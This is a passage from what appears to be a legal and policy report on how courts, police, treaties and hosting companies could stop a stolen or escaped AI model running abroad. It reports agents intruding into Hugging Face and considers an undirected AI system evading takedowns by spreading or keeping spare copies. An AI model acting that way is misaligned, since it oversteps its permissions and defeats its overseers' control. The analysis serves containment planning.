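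Within the United States, a criminal warrant reaches further than the civil seizure procedure. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge who finds probable cause can authorize agents to seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that agents with a warrant may search the premises of someone who is not a suspect, so they could take disks from an innocent host. Trade secret theft is a federal crime, and a court can order the forfeiture and destruction of the copies involved. But prosecutors decide whether to apply for a warrant, and the developer can only ask them to. To seize disks in another country, prosecutors would have to ask that country's authorities.

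Seizing servers can also harm people who have no part in the dispute. When the Justice Department shut down the file-storage site Megaupload in 2012, agents copied selected data from more than a thousand rented servers in Virginia and left the machines with the hosting firm, Carpathia. The firm said keeping them cost it about $9,000 a day, and Megaupload's ordinary customers could not get their files back. Police who seized processors from a busy AI data centre would probably do more damage, so a judge has reason to prefer an order that stops one account.

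### Ordering a company to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete models in 2019. The company was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how the FTC then made such orders regularly and private litigants began asking for them too. The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the unlawful data keeps most of the benefit, because a model trained on that data remains useful.

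In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, over allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and, within 90 days, the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. One commissioner, Rohit Chopra, said this made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In 2023 the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order banned Rite Aid from using such systems for security for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

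Wilf-Townsend thinks these orders were plausibly proportionate but objects to the rule behind them. The FTC's standard wording covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under this rule, a company must destroy a model if even a tiny part of its training data was unlawful, whether or not that part added to the model's value or to any harm. The FTC has justified deletion as a form of disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers hand over their gains. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, which the "no bad bytes" rule omits. He also fears that private claimants would use the threat of deletion to turn small claims into cases that could destroy a company.

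He proposes that courts instead weigh the defendant's culpability, the hardship to each side and to third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. As of 2025, he knew of no court that had ruled on the question. Supporters of deletion can fairly answer part of his argument by replying that large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business and that a narrower remedy may leave the wrongdoer with the model. But his test seems right for a model trained on a small amount of bad data.

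The objection largely disappears when the weights are stolen, because the whole file is stolen and the thief knows it. A harder case would be a hospital that obtained a leaked copy in good faith, trained it further on its own records and now relies on it. Under Wilf-Townsend's factors, a court might well let the hospital keep the model and pay a royalty, much as the judge in *Motorola v. Hytera* preferred a royalty to a permanent injunction. That would be reasonable in a commercial dispute. But if the reason for deletion is that the model is dangerous, the hospital's innocence matters much less, and in the balance of hardships the case for deletion would have to rest almost entirely on the danger to third parties.

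Both FTC orders are weak on verification. Each required the company to send the agency a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything. The agency can punish a false statement, but the requirement gives it no way to detect one. Facebook had already accepted similar written assurances from Cambridge Analytica, after learning in 2015 that the firm had its users' data and demanding deletion. In 2018, journalists and a former employee of the firm, Christopher Wylie, revealed that copies still existed. The British data protection regulator announced on 19 March that it would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's London offices, but did not get inside until the evening of 23 March. The firm had gone bankrupt by the time of the FTC's order.

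An inspector looking for leftover weights could search a company's storage for files with the same hash as the original, a hash being a short string computed from a file's contents. But changing one weight in a trillion changes the hash. Comparing the weights themselves, or the outputs of suspect models, would detect small alterations and perhaps further training, but would not find a copy on a hidden drive. A large company's sworn statement that no copies remain is still some evidence, more than a lone thief's would be, because many employees would know if it were false and any of them could report it.

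### Takedowns of botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. They are the closest precedent for stopping an AI system that has spread abroad, because the infected machines may be in a hundred countries and police have been shutting down botnets for over fifteen years. Most botnets are vulnerable because their machines regularly contact a command server for instructions, often by looking up a domain name, and whoever controls the server or the name can control the machines.

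In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet that sent spam, and the judge ordered 277 domain names cut off, according to Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010). The court could do this without finding the defendants because Verisign, which runs the master list of ".com" addresses, is in Virginia. The judge issued the order ex parte because notice would have let the defendants move the botnet and destroy evidence, according to slides in *DNS Abuse*, published by ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. The case ended in a default judgment that gave Microsoft the domains.

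The US government went further the next year against Coreflood, malware that stole banking credentials. It filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown defendants, and the judge let it seize 29 domain names and send infected machines a command to stop running the malware, Krebs on Security (2011) reported. The U.S. government (2011) told the court that on 12 April it had seized five command servers under search warrants and started two substitutes, which answered every infected computer with the stop command. Restarting a computer also restarted the malware, eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* explained, so the substitute server had to send the command again. To remove the malware, the FBI asked owners for written consent and cleaned 19,000 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*.

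Since December 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 has let a judge issue a criminal warrant for remote access to computers outside the judge's own district if someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is, or if the investigation concerns hacking that has damaged computers in at least five districts. The rule covers searching, seizing and copying data, and judges have also granted warrants to delete malware. While the amendment was under discussion, the Justice Department said the proposal did not purport to authorise searches in foreign countries.

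In 2023 researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, gained control of a command server for PlugX, spyware used by hackers sponsored by the Chinese government, and found that they could make the malware delete itself. Starting in August 2024, the US Justice Department obtained nine successive warrants to send that command to American computers. For other countries, Sekoia built an online portal in a week that let each country choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected machines, 22 expressed interest in cleaning them, and ten did so. It describes the operation as technically straightforward but legally complex.

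When the command servers are in several countries, police in each country can act under their own law, as they did against the Emotet botnet in January 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdictions with their own file, which infected computers everywhere downloaded as a routine update. The file cut each computer off from the botnet. In August 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used, through its own servers and instructed infected machines to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* shows that some of these machines were outside the United States, which raises the question of whether the FBI needed those countries' consent.

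The Sality botnet, which began as a virus in 2003, had no command server to seize. Its infected machines passed instructions directly to each other, and each kept a list of well-connected machines, called super peers, that relayed messages. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike fed false entries into these lists until the machines could no longer reach each other or the operator (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). CrowdStrike had to take the malware apart to learn how to do this, and called the operation its most complex botnet takeover to date.

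Operation Endgame, a joint campaign by European and North American police, has targeted the suppliers of criminal software since 2024. In June 2026, police removed SocGholish, malware that spreads through hacked websites, from 15,000 sites (Palmer, 2026, *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*). They also acted against Amadey and StealC that month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). The latest round, reported on 12 November, targeted StealC again, along with CastleRAT and Gootloader (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

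| Operation | Main legal means | Countries taking part | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Ex parte restraining order over domain names | United States | 70,000 to 90,000 computers cut off | ICANN |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Restraining order, search and seizure warrants | United States | Botnet shrank by more than 95 per cent | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Emotet, 2021 | Each country's powers over servers on its territory | 8 | About 1.6 million infected computers identified | Justice Department |
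| Qakbot, 2023 | US court authorisation and partner countries' action | 7 | More than 700,000 infected computers identified | Justice Department |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine US warrants; French judicial supervision elsewhere | 10 in the French-led campaign | About 4,258 US computers and networks; 5,539 addresses in the French-led campaign | Justice Department; Infosecurity Magazine |
| Sality, August 2026 | Domain seizures alongside the technical attack | 4 | More than 15,000 computers cut off | Martin |
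| Endgame, November 2026 | Coordinated national seizures | 9 | 235 servers and 257 domain names | Otto |

The shutdowns took hours or days, but the preparation took far longer. Waledac required months of investigation with outside researchers, according to Prince (2010) in *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court*. Police spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's servers before acting against them, according to Wired-Gov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol began supporting work on Sality in 2017 and that the partners held weekly calls in the last few weeks.

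Some of the networks came back. In April 2021 police uninstalled Emotet from all the infected computers they could reach, but it was running again by November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that Emotet's makers had partnered with another botnet, TrickBot, which installed a new version on machines it already controlled. Qakbot's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, stopped relying on a botnet and began tricking companies' employees into granting access. The indictment summarised in the Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges attacks as late as January 2025. Police took down 102 StealC servers in November 2026, only five months after the June seizures, so either the first round missed them or the operators had been rebuilding.

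The Waledac takedown worked better. Six months after the order, Microsoft had seen no new infections, although about 58,000 internet addresses still showed the old infection, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet*. But Microsoft went back to court in 2011 against Kelihos, a botnet it suspected had ties to Waledac. Taking the servers while the people behind them stay free seems to disrupt them for months, sometimes longer. Nobody has arrested Sality's operator either.

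### From botnets to models

Police stopped the Emotet botnet by putting their own file where infected machines would fetch it. A stolen weights file is complete and works without outside instructions, so police usually have no command server to impersonate or update to replace. The main exception is a group of agents whose programs run on many machines but send all their requests to one model server. That server is much like a botnet's command server, and seizing it would leave the programs with no model to call, at least until someone pointed them at another one. A thief who sells access to the model through a website also depends on a domain name. A court may be able to take the name away, but the model would keep running.

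The best reason for optimism about takedowns is the hardware that large models need. A model of a trillion weights at one byte each needs about a terabyte of chip memory to run at normal speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill thirteen of them, and in practice an operator would probably rent two servers with eight chips each. Very few hijacked home computers could contribute much. Police would therefore look for a large stolen model on machines in data centres, whose owners they can identify and whose operators keep billing records. Mapping these machines should take much less time than mapping Emotet. Police have less of this advantage when a model needs less memory. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the memory required, usually with some loss of quality, and small models run on a laptop.

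A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model can run, but a thief can still store spare copies of the weights. This makes it easier for a model thief to recover from a takedown than for a botnet operator. Emotet's makers needed ten months and another gang's help to start infecting machines again. A thief with a spare copy only has to rent new processors and upload the file. Uploading a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and finding a host that will accept another false name is likely to take longer.

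The targets may also fight back. Hackers at a Beijing company tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting their botnet of more than 200,000 devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. A capable AI system that no one directs might do better, or at least react sooner. It might also be hard to identify. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents, as Perez recounts. If such a system spread across many ordinary computers without a central server, the nearest precedent would be the Sality takedown, which depended on years of work and a flaw in how the machines kept their lists. An AI system might not have a similar flaw.

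### Using these orders in the example case

In the example case, no marshal or search team from A can enter the data centre in C. A civil seizure in A might still be useful if an employee took the weights and has a laptop there. C's police can seize the disks if the developer complains to them directly and C's law treats the conduct as a crime, or if A's prosecutors ask for help. If the hosting company cooperates, its technicians could copy the account's files and memory for the police and then stop the machines, without removing any disks.

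A deletion order against the customer would be almost useless, because nobody knows his name and he would have to certify his own compliance. It would be far better to direct the order at the hosting company, which has no reason to keep the weights, knows which storage the account used, and has directors in B who would risk a penalty for a false statement. The order should let the police take their copy before deletion and specify who guards it.

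Rule 41 would not help even if A were the United States, because the location of the machines is known and the customer rented them rather than hacking them. The hosting company also needs no warrant to access its own machines. If the customer were selling access through a ".com" address, an American court could have the domain name disabled within days. That would cut off his buyers, but the model would keep running in C.

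The most useful lesson from the botnet cases is to coordinate the timing. If the customer had accounts with hosts in several countries, the police forces would have to agree on a day and an hour, as the Endgame partners do, and shut down all the accounts together. If there were only a handful of known data centres and the companies were willing, preparation might take weeks instead of years. Until then, the model would have to stay running everywhere, because shutting down one account would warn the customer to move the file.

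## Mutual legal assistance between states

A prosecutor in state A who wants police to seize disks in state C has to ask C's government. The formal procedure is mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which one state gathers evidence or seizes property on its own territory for another state's criminal case. States without a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) between them can use a multilateral convention, or rely on the host state's own statute and a promise of similar help in return.

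### Sending the request

Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is for criminal cases, so a civil lawsuit by the developer is not enough to obtain it. The developer has to report the theft and persuade police or prosecutors to open an investigation. The investigation can begin before the thief is identified, but it requires reasonable grounds to suspect a crime.

The prosecutor then writes a request that sets out the facts, the offence, the evidence or property wanted, its location, and how it relates to the offence. A request that names the data centre, the customer account and the file has a much better chance than one for everything on a hosting company's servers, which would probably fail as too vague. The request must also be translated into the host state's language.

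The prosecutor normally sends the request to a central authority, an office that checks outgoing requests and receives incoming ones, rather than directly to a foreign court. In the United States, this is the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. In Argentina, it is the foreign ministry under most treaties, according to the G20 Anti-Corruption Working Group's *2023 Responses to Accountability Report Questionnaire* (2023). Without a treaty, requests usually go through embassies and foreign ministries, which adds an office on each side. The developer may hear little during this process. Britain's Home Office, for example, will neither confirm nor deny that a request exists, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Investigation* (2026).

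### What the host state checks

C's central authority checks the request against the treaty and C's own law. Many states require dual criminality, at least before they will search or seize anything. This means the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though the two laws need not use the same name for it.

Hacking into the developer's servers is a crime almost everywhere, so it would usually meet the requirement that the conduct be criminal in both states. By December 2025, 134 states had criminal law largely aligned with the main cybercrime treaty, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. An employee who copied the weights is a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the federal hacking statute by misusing a database he was entitled to search. If the employee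 was likewise entitled to access the weights, a prosecutor would have to rely on trade secret theft, which is not a crime in every host state. The TRIPS agreement requires criminal penalties for commercial copyright piracy and trademark counterfeiting, but lets each member decide whether to criminalize trade secret theft.

C can also refuse because it considers the offence political, or because helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". That last phrase is broad enough to let a government refuse because it finds the model useful. C can postpone its answer if it has its own investigation under way.

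If the central authority accepts the request, it sends it to a local prosecutor, who asks a judge for a warrant. The judge applies C's law. If the host state is the United States, for example, a federal judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign case, but only on the same showing of probable cause that an American case requires. Police then carry out the search, and the central authorities send the evidence back to the requesting state.

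In January 2012, the day after a judge issued the warrants, New Zealand police searched the home of Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, at the request of the United States. A High Court judge later found the warrants too broad. Higher courts restored them in 2014, but the Court of Appeal agreed that police should not have let copies of the drives go to the United States. Police already had the machines by the time anyone could challenge the warrants. A developer that mainly wants a model stopped may therefore not care much about a long dispute over handing the evidence to the requesting state.

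### How long it takes

The search may take a day, but the paperwork before and after it takes far longer. Practitioners in EU countries describe waiting several months to more than a year for the content of files held outside the Union. The often-quoted average of about ten months comes from a US presidential review group in 2013 and is too old to describe current practice. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* still lists varying response times and differing national procedures among the significant problems in obtaining electronic evidence.

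Even the EU's simplified version of mutual legal assistance is slow for dealing with a running model. Under a European Investigation Order, which a judge or prosecutor in one member state sends directly to a counterpart in another, the receiving authority normally has 30 days to decide whether to carry out the order and another 90 to do so. If the order is meant to stop someone from destroying or moving evidence, the authority should decide within 24 hours where practicable. Denmark and Ireland do not take part.

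### Faster channels

Under Article 29 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention and opened for signature in 2001, a state can ask another to preserve stored data quickly, before the formal request for assistance is ready. It must briefly summarise the facts and say that a formal request will follow. The receiving state cannot normally insist on dual criminality at this stage, although it may reserve the right to do so for offences outside the convention's own list. It must keep the data for at least 60 days, and then until it decides on the formal request. Article 35 requires every party to run a 24-hour contact point, so a preservation request could reach C within hours of the discovery.

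Article 32 of the Budapest Convention lets police read data in another member country without asking its government, but only if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. The thief will not agree, and the committee that oversees the convention has advised that hosting companies are unlikely to have this authority over their customers' files. The article also gives police no power to delete a file or stop a program.

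Many states have joined the Convention on Cybercrime, but several countries with many data centres have not, including China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists South Korea and Malaysia as invited to join but not yet members. Nearly every state belongs to the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime, which also provides for mutual legal assistance. But that treaty mainly concerns organised groups of three or more people, so it may not cover a thief acting alone.

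The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would speed up cooperation between states in emergencies. Its tools include joint investigations, direct requests to companies for customers' details and rapid cooperation when lives are at risk, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Article 9 lets states use the round-the-clock contact points to get stored data from a company without a formal MLA request. Article 10 may be more useful, because it covers emergency mutual assistance in general, which could include a seizure. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, which would cover a stolen model that is attacking a hospital but not one that is writing advertisements. The protocol is one ratification short of the five it needs to enter into force.

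The UN Convention against Cybercrime has similar provisions on preservation, contact points and seizure, and could eventually connect countries that have stayed out of the Budapest system. China, Russia and India have signed it (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Britain and Canada have also signed, but the United States has not (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The convention is a long way from being usable, and governments have not even agreed on rules of procedure for meetings of its parties (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Vietnam ratified the convention on the understanding that it would cooperate through separate agreements and on the basis of reciprocity, so its ratification may give other parties little that they did not already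 have.

Authorities can also bypass the host state's government and go directly to the company that holds the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. It also permits agreements that let each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) notes that Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. Foreign orders under these agreements must concern serious crime and identify a particular person, account or device, and they may not target Americans or people in the United States.

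The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send binding orders to a company's representative in another since 18 August 2026. A company has ten days to produce data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose failure would endanger people. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) explains that a company can be covered even if it has no servers in the EU. Ignoring an order can cost a company up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today* (2026).

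These short deadlines may not apply to every host. Apart from communications and internet-address services, the regulation covers companies for which storing data is a defining part of the service. A cloud company that stores customers' data qualifies, but one that only rents out processors might argue that it does not. Four months before the regulation's start date, ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reported that most of Europe was not ready. US law also bars American companies from giving the content of communications to foreign governments unless an exception applies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* urged the EU and the United States to solve this with a CLOUD Act agreement.

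Under a 2018 regulation, EU states recognise each other's orders to freeze property. If the issuing authority states that the matter is urgent, the receiving state has 48 hours to decide and another 48 to start carrying the order out. For computer-related crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state, the receiving state cannot require that the conduct also be a crime under its own law (dual criminality).

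| Channel | Position in late 2026 | Who can use it | Main time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | In force | 82 parties | Preservation for at least 60 days; no fixed limit for seizure | Council of Europe |
| Second Additional Protocol | Not in force; 4 ratifications of 5 | Nobody yet | "Rapidly expedited" in emergencies | Council of Europe |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Not in force; 3 ratifications of 40 | Nobody yet | No fixed limit for seizure | Propp |
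| CLOUD Act agreements | In force | United States with Britain and with Australia | Depends on the order | Chavez |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Applies since August 2026 | 26 EU states, all but Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in emergencies | ComplexDiscovery |
| EU freezing orders | Apply since December 2020 | 25 EU states, all but Denmark and Ireland | 48 hours to decide and 48 to act, if urgent | Regulation 2018/1805 |

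### What a request does to a running model

Most of these channels transfer information without affecting the machines that hold it. A CLOUD Act order can make a company hand over a copy of the weights, but the original keeps running. Chavez treats the American powers to obtain data and to cut off a service as having separate legal foundations. The e-Evidence Regulation similarly provides for orders to produce or preserve data, but not to shut down a system. It also covers only data that exists when the order is made, as Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes, so it would not capture the model's later activity.

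Preservation can even work against the developer. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) describes a preservation order as freezing data so that nobody can delete or alter it. The host might therefore have to keep the file that the developer wants destroyed. If the host complies by copying the customer's storage, it adds a copy of the weights, and a production order creates another for the police to hold as evidence. Preservation does not stop inference either. According to the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, preserved data need not become inaccessible, and legitimate users may continue to use it.

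A host can usually preserve the disks and stop the processors at the same time, and the developer should ask for both. The police may object, because they often want to keep an investigation secret and a customer whose model suddenly stops will guess that something is wrong. If the police hope to identify the customer when he next logs in, they may ask the host to leave the account running.

Still, the Budapest Convention provides a basis for stopping a model. Under Article 31, a state can ask another to "seize or similarly secure" stored data. Under Article 19, which lists the powers every party must give its own authorities, this includes taking the computer or disk, copying the data, and removing it or making it inaccessible. The explanatory report suggests using the last of these powers on dangerous data, such as virus programs and instructions for making bombs. The weights of a dangerous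 model would seem to fit this description.

Removing the model's file from storage would not stop a running model until the program restarted, because the model has already been loaded into the processors' memory. The request should therefore ask C's police to secure the file and also to secure the machines or end the running program. More importantly, Article 31 gives A only a right to request help, and C may act under its own law and refuse on the usual grounds.

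A freezing order may not stop a customer from using a model. The EU regulation defines it as a measure to prevent the destruction, transformation, removal, transfer or disposal of property, and does not mention use. A suspect can often keep living in a frozen house, for example. Freezing is also difficult because the processors belong to the host, which has done nothing wrong, and courts may disagree about whether a file of weights is property. Freezing the customer's money may work better, because a host will normally cut off someone who stops paying, but this is slow if the customer has paid in advance.

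### A system with no human behind it

All of these procedures depend on a crime, and a crime normally requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The Budapest Convention's offences of illegal access and interference with data or systems all require intent. If an AI system breaks into a company's servers with no one directing it, the damage may be the same as a hacker's, but a court cannot convict the system because it is not a person, and its developer may not have intended the break-in.

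In practice a prosecutor could often make the first request anyway. At the start, investigators see a break-in and an account under a false name, and cannot tell whether a person is responsible. The prosecutor could therefore honestly open a case against an unknown suspect and ask C for preservation, and perhaps for a seizure. This works best in the first days, when speed matters most. It becomes much harder if the developer has announced that its own system escaped, or once the evidence shows that nobody was in control. C could then fairly reply that there is no crime to investigate.

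Prosecutors might turn to the people who let the system loose. Some offences cover recklessness, such as the one in Britain's Computer Misuse Act that punishes a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer. But an engineer who started a test with weak safeguards may not have known that the system would do anything unauthorised. Charging the company does not solve this problem, because under the Budapest Convention a company can be liable for an offence that poor supervision made possible only if a natural person acting under its authority committed it. A criminal case against the developer's staff might also discourage them from helping to find the system.

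National differences make dual criminality even harder to establish. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Azerbaijan, one of the three states that have ratified the UN convention, declared that it would punish illegal access only if the offender breached security measures to obtain data, or had some other dishonest or criminal intent. Either would be difficult to show for an engineer whose test went wrong.

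The Budapest Convention's members have started to look at AI. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) called for a study of whether current criminal law covers offences "committed against and by means of AI systems". The study was due at the committee's October 2026 meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). An offence "by means of" an AI system ordinarily involves a person using it, so the wording does not obviously include a system that nobody directs.

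For such a system, C's law on public safety, dangerous equipment or network security may be a better basis for action than A's criminal case. Police and regulators can sometimes act against a danger without proving that anyone committed a crime. But MLA does not oblige C to use those powers for A's benefit.

### The example case

Suppose first that C wants to help and that both A and C belong to the Budapest Convention. The developer reports the theft to A's police, who ask C's 24-hour contact point the same day to preserve the account. A's police should also send C the evidence of the theft, which Article 26 lets them do without waiting for a request. C's police can use that evidence to open their own investigation, since using stolen files on machines in C, or renting those machines under a false name, may well be an offence there.

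The fastest way to stop the model is probably for C's police to work on a domestic case, because they could ask a local judge for a warrant without waiting for A's formal request. With a well-prepared file and a willing judge, they might secure the machines within a few days. A would still have to send the formal request, because its prosecutors need evidence that their own courts will accept, but that request could take months without leaving the model running. If A and C were both in the EU, A could also use the European Investigation Order's 24-hour track to stop anyone from moving the disks.

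Meanwhile, A could ask the hosting company in B for the customer's details. The response might take ten days if A is an EU state and the company offers its services there, or many months if A has to use ordinary mutual legal assistance. Those records are the most likely place to find a trace of any second account the customer has elsewhere. The police would therefore have to decide whether to stop the copy in C before the records arrive, at the risk of losing track of another copy.

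If C does not want to help, A has very little recourse under the procedure. C can ask for more information, postpone its answer, cite its essential interests or simply not reply. It can also suspend the arrangement altogether, as Hong Kong did in 2020 with its MLA agreement with the United States during a wider political dispute. C may also have a law like China's 2018 statute on international criminal assistance, which forbids companies and individuals in the country from giving evidence to foreign authorities without government approval. Under such a law, the host's staff in C could be penalized for cooperating with A directly.

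A could complain that C had broken a treaty, but the one case of this kind to reach judgment at the International Court of Justice is discouraging. Djibouti asked France for the file on the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel, and France refused. In 2008 the court held that France had broken their treaty by not giving its reasons, but it treated that finding as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to hand over the file. The case took more than two years. A may not be able to bring such a case under the UN convention at all, since all three states that have ratified it so far have opted out of the clause allowing disputes to go to the court.

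Asking an unfriendly state for help is also risky. A's request must be specific enough to identify the data centre, the account and the file. C's government could learn from it that one of the world's most capable models is running on its territory, and its police could seize the disks under C's own law and keep them.

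## What cloud providers and other intermediaries can be made to do

A hosting company can close a customer's account in minutes, wherever its machines are, without a treaty request or a warrant. Whether it does depends on its legal risks, its contract with the customer and how convincing the complaint is. Sites that store files for download, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can also obstruct a thief, as can the network and domain companies that connect a model to its users. Legislators wrote most of the rules for these businesses with songs, videos and posts in mind, so they fit a site that offers weights for download much better than a company that rents out processors.

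### Takedown notices to download sites

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 added a safe harbour, section 512, to the American copyright statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a company that stores files for users owes no damages for the users' infringement if it did not know about the infringement, earned nothing directly from infringement it could control, and removes the file "expeditiously" once it knows. It must also have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but it does not have to search for infringement.

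The copyright owner sends a written notice that identifies the work and the file and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. No judge reviews it. The site removes the file and tells the user, who can send a counter-notice that gives a name and address and accepts the jurisdiction of a US court. Unless the owner then sues, the site must restore the file 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, or lose its protection against a claim by the user. The owner can also get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify the user. Someone who uploaded stolen weights under a false name is unlikely to send a truthful counter-notice.

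A takedown notice can work even if the copyright claim is weak, as a claim over model weights probably is. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* says the company considers it important to keep its safe harbour, so it has little reason to test the claim. A notice sent for Meta (2023) on 20 March targeted a tool for downloading the company's LLaMA model. By the next day GitHub had applied the notice to the tool and every copy on the site, 403 repositories in all. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that a file infringes is liable for damages, but a developer that sincerely holds a doubtful legal view is not knowingly misrepresenting anything.

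Removing so many copies at once can remove lawful ones too. In 2026, the source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked, though no model weights did. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 project folders, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some developers received notices for copies of code that Anthropic itself had made public. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, and Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* is a similar collection, so other people can learn from a notice what to search for.

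Takedown notices can't remove the copies people keep on their own drives. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM 2 model a few hours after release because it had missed a required test, but 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. When a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model in January 2024, the French company's chief executive did not demand its removal and only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. Notices work better against people who want to stay within the law. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the open-source project Heretic removed its modified Llama models from every weight repository it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice.

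Section 512 covers only copyright, so a developer that relies on trade secret law has no equivalent notice to send in the United States. It may also face the section 230 defence that Google used against the Canadian search order. But section 230 also helps a provider that wants to cooperate, because it protects online services from civil liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

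The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers more kinds of claim. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for storing illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it acts promptly once it does. "Illegal content" means information that breaks EU or national law on any subject, which should include stolen trade secrets. Article 16 requires every host to let people report such content. A report gives the host knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report might meet that test if it showed that the hosted file had the same hash as the developer's weights and included a police report of the theft. A report claiming that a rival had further trained and disguised the stolen weights probably would not.

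A site has a harder decision if nobody stole the model but someone considers it dangerous. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, suggest that a site could judge a model by what its maker intended, by how people have actually misused it, or by what it could do. Intentions are the easiest to check because the maker usually describes them. The other two tests require investigation or technical skill that a small moderation team may not have. A few laws treat a tool like the content it produces. British law on child abuse images, for example, also covers data that someone can convert into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would qualify. But usually no comparable law covers a model that is merely good at hacking, and the site then has no illegal content to remove.

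### Whether renting processors counts as hosting

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Its preamble lists cloud computing as an example. A company that rents out processors usually also stores the customer's files on attached drives, so it is probably a host with respect to the weights file. It is less clear whether the safe harbour also covers running the model, because the processors use the file to produce something new. A company that leases out a whole machine and leaves the customer to operate it has a weaker claim to be a host. A landlord that supplies only floor space, power and cooling is probably not one.

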